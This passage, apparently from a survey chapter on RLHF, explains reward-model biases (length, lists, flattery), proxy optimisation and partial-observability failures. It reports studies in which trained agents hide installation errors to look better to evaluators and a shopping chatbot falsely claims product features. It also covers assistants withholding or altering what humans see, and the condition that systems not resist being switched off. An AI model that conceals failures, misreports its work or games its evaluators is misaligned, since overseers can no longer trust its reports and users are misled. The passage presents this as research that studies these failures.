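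Nobody writes these features by hand, and they cover far more than a robot's three or four. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes readable features inside one reward model, including one for ethical considerations such as privacy and another for structured, analytical content. A large model therefore probably has some features related to accuracy and to kindness, whereas the robot had none for the table.

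Some of what people respond to is not in the text. If a vegan and a meat-eater send the same request for a pasta recipe and get the same answer, an ordinary reward model receives identical input for both, so it has to give the answer the same score. The vegan's rejection then looks like noise. A larger reward model would have the same problem unless it also received information about the user.

Other properties are visible in the text, but the training data do not separate them from whatever usually accompanies them. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) analyse a favourable case in which the learner receives the true rewards, which are an exact weighted sum of its features. Even then, the learner cannot identify the weights exactly if the examples do not span the whole feature space. It can still find a good policy if a growing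 dataset eventually covers almost all the features it will encounter, and the remaining shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts. This is reassuring for prompts that resemble the training data, but much less so for unfamiliar ones.

The limit that Bobu and colleagues describe should be more serious for a reward model with thousands of features than for a robot with three. If the model predicts 70% of choices correctly, the other 30% may come from careless evaluators or from careful ones who responded to something the model cannot represent. The accuracy figure alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

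### A comparison comes without a reason

A reward model receives an evaluator's choice but not the reason for it, as with the two answers about ibuprofen. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) observes that people easily resolve this kind of ambiguity using background knowledge. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, nobody concludes that the student likes names that come early in the alphabet. A standard Bradley-Terry model lacks this knowledge and treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason.

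Preference data sometimes cannot show which property evaluators are responding to. Suppose one answer in every pair is both more accurate and longer, and evaluators choose it 73% of the time. If each property counts as one unit, any two weights for accuracy and length that add up to 1 fit these choices equally well.

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Predicted choice of a long, accurate answer over a short, inaccurate one | Predicted choice of a short, accurate answer over a long, inaccurate one |
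|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |

Choosing between the rows requires pairs in which one answer is more accurate and the other is longer. A million more pairs like the existing ones would not help. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects real conflicts of this kind to test reward models. It selects pairs from the Arena comparison site in which the user preferred the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting.

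Length and formatting are the best-studied confounds because they are easy to measure and differ in most pairs of answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks text representations into readable features, to find what distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones. A small number of features accounted for most of the preference signal across seven datasets. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number at five to ten for six datasets and gave "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers" as an example of such a feature.

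Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) tested whether reward models rely on such features more than people do. They rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority view with the choices of four open reward models and three commercial language models. The models chose the list-like version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five features, their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed more than half the time.

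The training data showed a milder tendency in the same direction. When only one of two answers used a list, evaluators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, which separated these features from the qualities that usually accompany them, more of a feature went with slightly lower human approval (average correlation −0.12) but a higher reward-model score (+0.36). Lists were an exception, since the reward models' preferences differed from people's only around 15% of the time. Most people evidently liked the lists, so a reward model that favours them partly reflects a real preference.

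A small amount of misleading data can teach a reward model to prefer a format. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes adding false labels to a dataset of 71,600 pairs. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the preferred answer differed from the other only in its use of bold type, so a preference about bold type was all the model could learn from those pairs. In another 1.4%, the preferred answer was formatted as a list. After training, the model chose bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

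### Correcting for length and formatting

Removing the suspect examples reduced the format preference in that experiment, but it also removed useful information, and the reward model became substantially less accurate on a general benchmark. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added pairs in which the exaggerated version was labelled as worse. Their reward models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, still almost a third of cases, without a loss in overall benchmark performance.

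Another approach is to adjust the scores instead of the data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) proposes a correction for several format effects at once, including length, bold type, the number of paragraphs and exclamation marks. But a correction developed on one set of answers can fail on another. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a length correction that, on unfamiliar data, increased the correlation between length and score from 0.37 to 0.44 in one reward model and made no significant difference in another.

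Even a correction that works can move the problem to a different feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted points for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
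| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the harm. Lamparth and colleagues think cutting expressions of doubt raises the score in two ways, by shortening the answer and by making it sound more confident, which reward models tend to favour. They ran each setting four times but tested only one small model, so the size of the effect may differ in others. Length can also be linked to sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Among 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore make a model more sycophantic,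 although the researchers found no significant change in sycophancy in the model they trained.

These side effects are easy to miss when researchers test a corrected reward model only on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a collection can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or damaged quality, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The result depends on which answers the policy produces after training, and these depend on the policy that the developer started with. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found that none came with enough evidence to establish that it had succeeded. They recommend using the corrected model to train a policy or select answers, then measuring other features, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. This can detect a shift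 in bias only if it moves to one of the measured features.

### What happens to the attributes a score leaves out

A reward model can detect length and confidence, but its score omits some other attributes altogether. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this problem with a simple model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Because resources are limited, beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. A system optimises a proxy that covers only some of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum.

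If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the system could not yet have reached its final state. The system reduces the omitted attributes because they take up resources it can use elsewhere, even though the proxy doesn't penalize them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose none can fall below zero and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure. If the service starts with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being, optimisation could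 proceed as follows.

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy and utility rise together at first, so the designers would have good reason to be pleased. Utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes are equal. From there to the proxy's optimum, the proxy rises from 10 to 14.1 while utility falls from 20 to 14.1. The trade-off is worst at the end, where the final gain of about 0.1 in the proxy lowers utility by nearly 2 points.

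Optimising the same proxy can also leave utility higher than it was at the start. If a service began with revenue at 10 and everything else at zero, its utility would rise from 10 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger result, that utility eventually falls without limit, needs further conditions. One is that some omitted attribute can become bad enough to outweigh any gain elsewhere, which the floor at zero prevents here. The basic theorem also depends on competition for resources. If better engagement automatically improved well-being, the system could not sacrifice one for the other.

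Human comparisons do not fit this model exactly, because an evaluator choosing between two answers can consider every attribute. In practice, the score can still fail to reflect an attribute because the evaluator does not notice it, the reward model cannot represent it, or it always varies together with something else in the comparisons. Training on the score will then affect that attribute much as the recommender in the example affects well-being.

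### Changing the proxy as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a more hopeful result. Suppose the designers can regularly inspect the world, then replace the proxy or switch the system off. At each inspection, they choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity for the proxy. Sensitivity is the extra utility gained per unit of the limited resource. In the example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2s), where s is its current level, so the scarcest attributes have the highest sensitivity. At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5, and diversity and well-being about 0.07, so the designers should begin with a proxy for revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal at 0.1, and the designers should switch the system off.

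With these updates, utility is guaranteed to improve until the most sensitive attributes no longer stand out from the next one. The guarantee has several conditions:

- The person sees the full state of the world and can tell which attributes matter most at that moment.
- The system wastes nothing, so it reduces an omitted attribute only when this pays for a gain in the proxy.
- The world changes slowly enough for the person to update the proxy before improvement turns into harm.
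- The system does not interfere with the person's ability to change its goal or switch it off.

Without the second condition, a system could destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The safest choice in the worst case would then be to switch the system off immediately.

In practice, these conditions hold only partly. Evaluators usually see an answer but not its effects, so they are far from seeing the full state. Nothing in ordinary RLHF prevents waste either, because a reward model that ignores an attribute gives the policy no reason to preserve it. Developers have the most influence over speed. They can collect new judgements after each round of training, and the penalty for drifting from the starting policy limits how much it changes in a round. But once they release a chatbot to millions of people, its effects on habits or trust may spread long before anyone measures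 them. The final condition concerns the system's behaviour, and the proof assumes that it holds.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider holding the omitted attributes constant as a safeguard. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in utility. If diversity and well-being both stay at 5 while revenue moves from 1 to 5 and engagement from 7 to 5, the proxy rises from 8 to 10 and utility also rises by 2. However, the system has to protect attributes that nobody has listed. RLHF's drift penalty is a crude substitute because it discourages harmless changes as well as harmful ones.

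### Asking for more than a choice

When a comparison doesn't show why someone preferred an answer, developers could ask for the reason. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, calls pairwise comparison "just a very limited way to provide feedback". People can also demonstrate a task, correct part of an answer or describe what they want. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes using expert models to generate six types of feedback, including corrections and descriptions, so that researchers can study them side by side. Metz and colleagues note a tension between letting people express themselves fully and collecting feedback that a system can easily learn from.

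A single comparison provides at most one bit of information. Choosing one reason from a list of ten could add up to 3.3 bits, and even a fraction of that information can resolve an ambiguity that no number of extra comparisons would. In the earlier example, one credible statement that an evaluator cared about accuracy and not length would pick out the first row of the table. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* describes a method that also learns from what people leave out. Someone who says they chose a mushroom for its colour and shape suggests that its weight doesn't matter to them.

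Corrections also narrow down the reason, by showing which part of an output was wrong and often what should replace it. This fits what Don-Yehiya and colleagues found, that users' remarks helped models repair flawed answers. But corrections can be ambiguous too, as the pushes on the robot arm were.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested named reasons in two experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. For each experiment, a language model suggested reasons for choosing many different options, then condensed them into ten dimensions, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. Each participant made 20 choices. After each choice, some saw three inferences about their preferences and could confirm or remove them, while others adjusted the inferences on a five-level scale. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in a model's accuracy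 at predicting choices it had not trained on.

| Change to the method | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Using the ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Also letting people confirm or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Also letting people adjust inferences on a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The largest gain came from restricting the model to reasons that a language model rated as plausible, which required no extra feedback from participants. This restriction gave the model something like the background knowledge people use when they ignore alphabetical order. Participants' own edits helped most when the model had data on few choices, and less as the data grew.

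People's explanations also weren't always reliable guides to their choices. Participants who confirmed or removed inferences about films preferred the resulting summaries of their taste, but those summaries predicted their choices no better. This is a reason to check people's explanations against their later choices before training on them. Chatbot answers may also be harder than films to describe with a short list of dimensions. Fifteen named dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation among chatbot answers, while ten captured about 15% among films. The researchers did not test the chatbot dimensions with participants.

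Liu and colleagues look for the cause of an unsatisfactory answer in the training comparisons. Their method finds the comparisons whose features, in combination, best reproduce those of the answer. It then reduces the influence of those comparisons on the reward model and adjusts the policy. In their experiments, this improved a model that had already gone through RLHF. However, the search relies on the model's own features, so it may miss the real cause if those features do not capture it.

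A menu of reasons has a similar limit, because people can't select a dimension it doesn't list. Free comments and demonstrations can introduce new dimensions. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a follow-up to the work on robot arms, a low estimate of β makes the robot stop updating its goal and start learning a new feature from the person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that identifies which of its features have received too little supervision and requests demonstrations aimed at them. This should help when earlier demonstrations have left the importance of a feature, such as the laptop distance, unclear. To detect that it lacks a feature for the table, the robot would still need some sign that its existing features don't explain what people are doing.

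## What evaluators do not see

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) reports that the evaluators, who watched videos, sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. They approved of these apparent grasps, so the training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

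These evaluators knew what they wanted, and their judgements were reasonable given the camera angle. Hiring more evaluators would not have helped much, because anyone watching from that angle would tend to make the same mistake.

Chatbot users often see only part of what the model did. Lang and colleagues point out that people rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it read, and that programming assistants do much of their work in the background. Even when evaluators can see the work, they sometimes don't have time to check it, as when a log runs to thousands of lines.

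### Rewarding what looks good

When a Boltzmann-rational evaluator sees everything, unlimited comparisons are enough to determine the best policy. Lang and colleagues change one assumption. The evaluator no longer sees the trajectory s, only an observation o that it produces, such as a video or a log. From o they form a belief B(s | o), the probability they give to each trajectory that might have happened, and they compare observations by the return they expect:

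P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′))).

Here G(s) is the true return of a trajectory, and (B·G)(o) is the average of G over the possible trajectories, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. An evaluator who thinks a log is equally likely to come from a trajectory with a return of 10 or one with a return of 0 will treat it as having a return of 5.

A developer who uses ordinary RLHF leaves out this step and treats each choice as a judgement of what really happened. If each trajectory always produces the same observation O(s), the reward model learns, up to a constant,

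G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)),

which measures how good the trajectory looks. The training then maximises J_obs, the policy's average apparent return, although the developer wanted to maximise J, its average true return.

The two would be equal for an ideal reasoner who knew exactly which policy they were judging. For example, someone who knew that an agent always hides its failures would interpret silence as failure. Real evaluators don't know the policy that well, especially while training is changing it, and the policy can benefit when their beliefs fit a different policy.

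### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define a trajectory's overestimation error as the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its underestimation error as the amount by which it looks worse. Let E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) be the averages of these errors under a policy π. Then

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

A policy can therefore raise its apparent return by doing better work, by making the evaluator overestimate it more, or by making the evaluator underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues name two harmful patterns, which they define by comparison with a reference policy, here the truly best one:

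- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher apparent return than the reference, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the policy less than the reference, but its true return is lower.

Deceptive inflation doesn't require an intent to deceive, since it is defined only in terms of the evaluator's errors and the apparent return. Overjustification is harder to recognise as a fault because it makes the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

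By the paper's main theorem, a policy that is optimal for RLHF but not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly optimal policy that RLHF would reject. The proof follows from the equation above. The RLHF policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This requires a higher E⁺ (deceptive inflation), a lower E⁻ (overjustification), or both.

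The result also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The result assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and it doesn't quantify how much harm the policy does.

### The hidden error message

In the paper's main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics chip and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the chip. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1, and installing CUDA adds another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction to the installation that discards error messages. If this hides a failure, the reward falls by a further r, because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

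The evaluator reads only the log. If only the drivers appear in the log, the agent either stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. The evaluator gives the hidden failure a probability of p_H. The table uses two settings from the paper's experiments, both with r = 1.

| Policy | True return, CUDA works 50% of the time | Apparent return, p_H = 50% | True return, CUDA works 10% of the time | Apparent return, p_H = 90% |
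|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If installing CUDA succeeds half the time, the agent should try it and show any errors. RLHF instead teaches the agent to hide errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation, because hiding them looks 1 point better to the evaluator, although it is actually half a point worse. The evaluator deducts 5 points for a visible failure and p_H(5 + r) for unexplained silence, where p_H is the probability they assign to a hidden failure. Hiding therefore scores better whenever p_H is below 5/(5 + r), or 83% with r = 1. Even an evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is three times as likely as an innocent explanation (p_H = 75%) would train the agent to hide errors.

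When installing CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But the evaluator is now so suspicious that stopping looks terrible. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail and to leave the errors visible, because this at least proves that it hid nothing. This behavior is called overjustification, and it loses the agent 3.5 points on average.

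More suspicious evaluators would solve the first problem, but the second remains however much they trust or suspect the agent. If the agent tries CUDA and hides any errors, a failed attempt leaves the same log as stopping, and a successful one leaves a better log. Stopping therefore never looks best as long as CUDA has any chance of working. As a result, ordinary RLHF will not train the agent to stop, even though stopping is the right choice whenever that chance is below a third.

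In another task, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a mathematics library, which works half the time. Success adds 5 to the reward and failure subtracts 1. A successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log, which subtracts 1 because the evaluator dislikes reading it. The agent should try to install NumPy without the log. But if the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success, the agent learns to stop after installing Python, since the evaluator will probably assume that NumPy was installed too. If the evaluator is only 10% sure, the agent learns to produce the log.

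Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training agents on the choices of a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they controlled. In the CUDA task, the switch from hiding errors to showing them occurred exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy task, the results matched the theory in all but four of the settings they tried. These tests confirm the mathematics, but they don't measure how often real evaluators hold beliefs that produce such failures.

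### Differences in value that leave no trace

Taking the evaluator's beliefs into account does not always solve this problem. Developers who know those beliefs exactly and have unlimited comparisons can work out (B·G)(o), the return the evaluator expects from each observation, up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove that this is sometimes not enough to recover G.

A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding error messages, because there were no errors to discard. Success is worth 10 in either case. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, a learner can infer from the feedback only that their average value is 10. Values of 0 for a success with errors shown and 20 for a success with errors hidden have the same average, so they fit every choice the evaluator could make. If CUDA works half the time, a learner that settled on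 those values would rate showing errors at −1.5 and hiding them at 8, so it would hide them.

To state this in general, Lang and colleagues treat the steps as matrices. Γ turns the rewards of separate states into the returns of whole trajectories, and B turns those returns into the evaluator's expectations. Suppose someone changes the return function by adding D to it. The feedback stays the same if B·D = 0, which means that the change averages out to nothing under every belief the evaluator forms. Such changes make up the kernel of B, written ker B. D must also be a change that some assignment of rewards to states could produce, which places it in the image of Γ, written im Γ. The ambiguity is the overlap,

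ker B ∩ im Γ,

and a return function fits the feedback exactly when it equals G + D + c, where D is in the ambiguity and c is a constant. In the CUDA example, D takes 10 from one kind of success and gives 10 to the other, and 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0. Unlike a shift of reward between the steps of a trajectory, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

The ambiguity disappears in the NumPy task because the other logs are clear, even though the evaluator there is also unsure what a silent log means. Comparing failed NumPy installations with and without Python shows how much Python is worth, and therefore how much stopping after Python is worth. The evaluator's value for the silent log is a weighted average, with known weights, of that value and the value of a quiet success. If they think success has a probability of 10% and value the silent log at 0.5 more than stopping, a quiet success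 must be worth 5 more than stopping. An unclear observation does no harm if clear ones determine all but one of the values averaged in it.

Lang and colleagues tested a version of RLHF that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs when fitting the reward model. Ordinary RLHF selected the wrong policy in all four of their cases, while the new version selected the best policy in three.

| Task and evaluator's belief | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models beliefs | Best policy |
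|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works 50% of the time; 50% suspicion of hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Show errors |
| CUDA works 10% of the time; 90% suspicion of hidden failure | Show errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy; 90% confidence that silence means success | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy; 10% confidence that silence means success | Install with detailed log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

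The only failure was in the CUDA task, where ambiguity remains. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the success in the other CUDA case was luck, because their theory predicts ambiguity there too. The firm evidence therefore comes from the two NumPy cases, in a toy environment with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the learner knew perfectly.

If the feedback and a model of the evaluator's beliefs together leave no ambiguity about the evaluator's values, the model need not be perfect, because small errors in it cause only small errors in the inferred values. If ambiguity remains, modelling beliefs can make the outcome worse. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF.

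### Modelling what people think they saw

People watching a robot or reading a log don't form a probability for every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe their beliefs in terms of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". Each feature i has a true strength f_i in a trajectory, a strength b_i that the evaluator believes it has, and a weight w_i that measures how much the evaluator likes it. The trajectory's true value is the sum of the w_i·f_i, but the evaluator's rating is the sum of the w_i·b_i. If the learner is given the evaluator's belief that the hand was holding the ball, it can attribute their approval to holding the ball.

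In a small example, a child called Alice cares about four features of stories. Her ratings of four stories are enough to find the weight she gives each feature.

| Story | Features | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule-breaking 1, moral lessons 1 | −3 |
| 2 | Non-linear storytelling 1, moral lessons 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Scariness 1, moral lessons 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Non-linear storytelling 3, moral lessons 2 | 4 |

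The only weights that fit are −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. The ambiguity disappears because the stories, as Alice understands them, vary in enough ways to separate the effects of the features.

Suppose someone rates four pieces of code and fails to notice that one contains a security vulnerability. They rate all four as if none were vulnerable, so their ratings contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are. A reward function that rewards vulnerabilities fits these ratings as well as the correct one does.

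Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice, removes the ambiguity. Its rating shows how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities, and the learner can apply the same penalty to the vulnerability the evaluator missed. But the learner needs information about which one was missed. If it modeled the evaluator as having noticed both, it would have one rating with the full penalty and one with none, and its best fit would put the penalty at half the true size.

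This suggests a practical use for examples that evaluators understand well. Evaluators need to catch each kind of flaw at least some of the time, though not every instance, and the developer needs a record of what they caught. The correction also requires a learner that can detect the flaws evaluators miss.

Developers can't list everything an evaluator thinks about, so Lang and Forré suggest using a large model's internal features in place of the evaluator's own. This can work if the model's features are rich enough to express the evaluator's concepts and beliefs as weighted sums. But a richer model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model of the evaluator, and often more, because it allows for values the evaluator doesn't have.

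Feedback can be less ambiguous when the learner knows what the evaluator is indifferent to. Lang and Forré give the example of a hand that moves around a two-by-two grid and has to press a button, while the evaluator watches from below and can't see how high the hand is. The feedback is ambiguous if the learner may assign different values to a scene and its mirror image, but not if it knows that the evaluator doesn't care about a scene's orientation. The proposal to use large models is still theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments.

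### Why a helpful assistant might withhold information

In the CUDA task, the agent hides errors because its reward depends on how its work looks. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever do the same. They study assistance games in which the human and the assistant may each have only a partial view.

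The assistant sometimes reveals errors of its own accord. In one game, it tries to install CUDA, with a 50% chance of success, on a machine that keeps no log unless the assistant switches logging on. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if CUDA is working and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the human does nothing. The best assistant switches logging on, because the human then runs the experiment only when CUDA is working, and both players gain 0.5 on average.

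Emmons and colleagues define interference as an action that gives the human less information than another action with otherwise identical effects. They find three reasons why a well-meaning assistant might do this.

One reason for an assistant to hide information from a human is to pass on something it knows. Suppose a human wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the rest of the system. If it deletes the incompatible ones from the list, even someone who assumes the list is complete will pick a version that works. Each deletion removes a true fact, but a human who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the short list than from the full one. The assistant doesn't need to delete anything if it can tell the human which versions to avoid. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this always works in practice, because messages take time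 to read and people can misunderstand them.

The assistant may also have an incentive to alter what the human sees in order to learn what they prefer. Suppose it will later choose between two types of computer on the human's behalf, but both machines available now are the same type. If it alters the display so that one appears to be the other type, it can learn the human's preference from their choice. Many people would object to this even if it helped them later. The incentive disappears if the assistant and the human can talk to each other.

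The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual page, which reveals the exact values, or a short summary, which reveals only which setting is better. After reading the summary, the human expects the better setting to be worth 4, picks it 98% of the time, and gets 3.93 on average. With the full page, the human picks it 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86.

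The summary does slightly better because people in the Boltzmann model take less care when they learn that little is at stake. Learning that the stakes are high hardly helps them, since they were already careful enough. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by noting that long pages are easier to misread, which is plausible but not included in the calculation.

A rule against withholding information would forbid the useful list along with the hidden error. An evaluator who sees only the shortened output can't tell which of the two it is. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the assistant's policy can form well-calibrated beliefs even if the assistant withholds information. In Lang and colleagues' model, an ideal evaluator who knew the policy would not be misled either. This gives developers a reason to have the system report what it left out and why, although evaluators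 would need a way to check the report.

### Judging after the consequences

The missing facts in these examples already exist, and someone with better access could look them up. But a person who rates advice on first reading can only forecast its consequences, and the chatbot's own words influence that forecast.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for feedback after the consequences of a conversation are known. Waiting for real consequences can be slow, and exposing people to bad ones raises ethical problems, so they simulate the consequences instead. A user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. Another language model, the "world model", predicts what happens next, and the evaluator sees this outcome before judging the conversation. The prediction doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the options, so the chatbot can't improve the predicted outcome by exaggerating.

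Liang and colleagues show that the effect of the unseen future shrinks exponentially with the number of steps the evaluator sees. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and each later reward counts 10% less than the one before. If the evaluator sees no later steps, the unseen remainder could shift a comparison by up to 9 points. This falls to 3.1 points after ten further steps and 0.05 after fifty.

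The main test of the method used a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three options whose features only the chatbot can see. The customer's utility is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy something without the feature. If they buy a suitable product, their utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price they paid. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and evaluators and supplied 11,000 comparisons for each task. In the hindsight condition, the evaluator learned whether the purchase had the required feature. The table shows results for one small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, trained with reinforcement learning.

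| Feedback used in training | Simulated satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, the simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but at least 71% of them must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products didn't have. Hindsight made average utility positive, even when a weaker model produced the simulations. This supports the claim that the predictions needn't be very accurate to remove the incentive to exaggerate.

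Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of a slightly newer chatbot, Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirement, and could keep or return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
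| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who compared only the first ratings would have found no meaningful difference between a chatbot that usually helped and one that left most of its customers with regrets. The difference in later ratings was large and statistically very clear.

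The study is less informative about slower and more personal consequences. Participants shopped for requirements the researchers had assigned, spent none of their own money and learned the outcome within minutes. The training feedback also came from a language model. To check it, the researchers asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios, and in all ten the majority preferred the same store as the model. This is encouraging, but ten out of ten would not be very surprising even if the true agreement rate were only about 75%.

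Evaluators can miss things even in hindsight. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted a cheap dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only one option qualified, at $950, although another with the same racks cost $770. The customer bought the $950 dishwasher, which did have adjustable racks, and had no reason to complain. Evaluators who see the result of one choice don't see the results of the alternatives, so a chatbot can still gain from not mentioning those alternatives.

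A simulated outcome also can't reflect facts missing from the world model. If the model doesn't include the danger of taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner, it will predict that the patient feels better, and the evaluator will reward the bad advice. The chatbot can't cause that error through persuasion, but training can still steer it towards advice whose results the world model overestimates. Simulated hindsight therefore reduces the incentive to mislead, but only people who have followed the advice can report its real results, and a single good outcome may still be luck.

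## When human judgement is accurate, and what its errors do to learning

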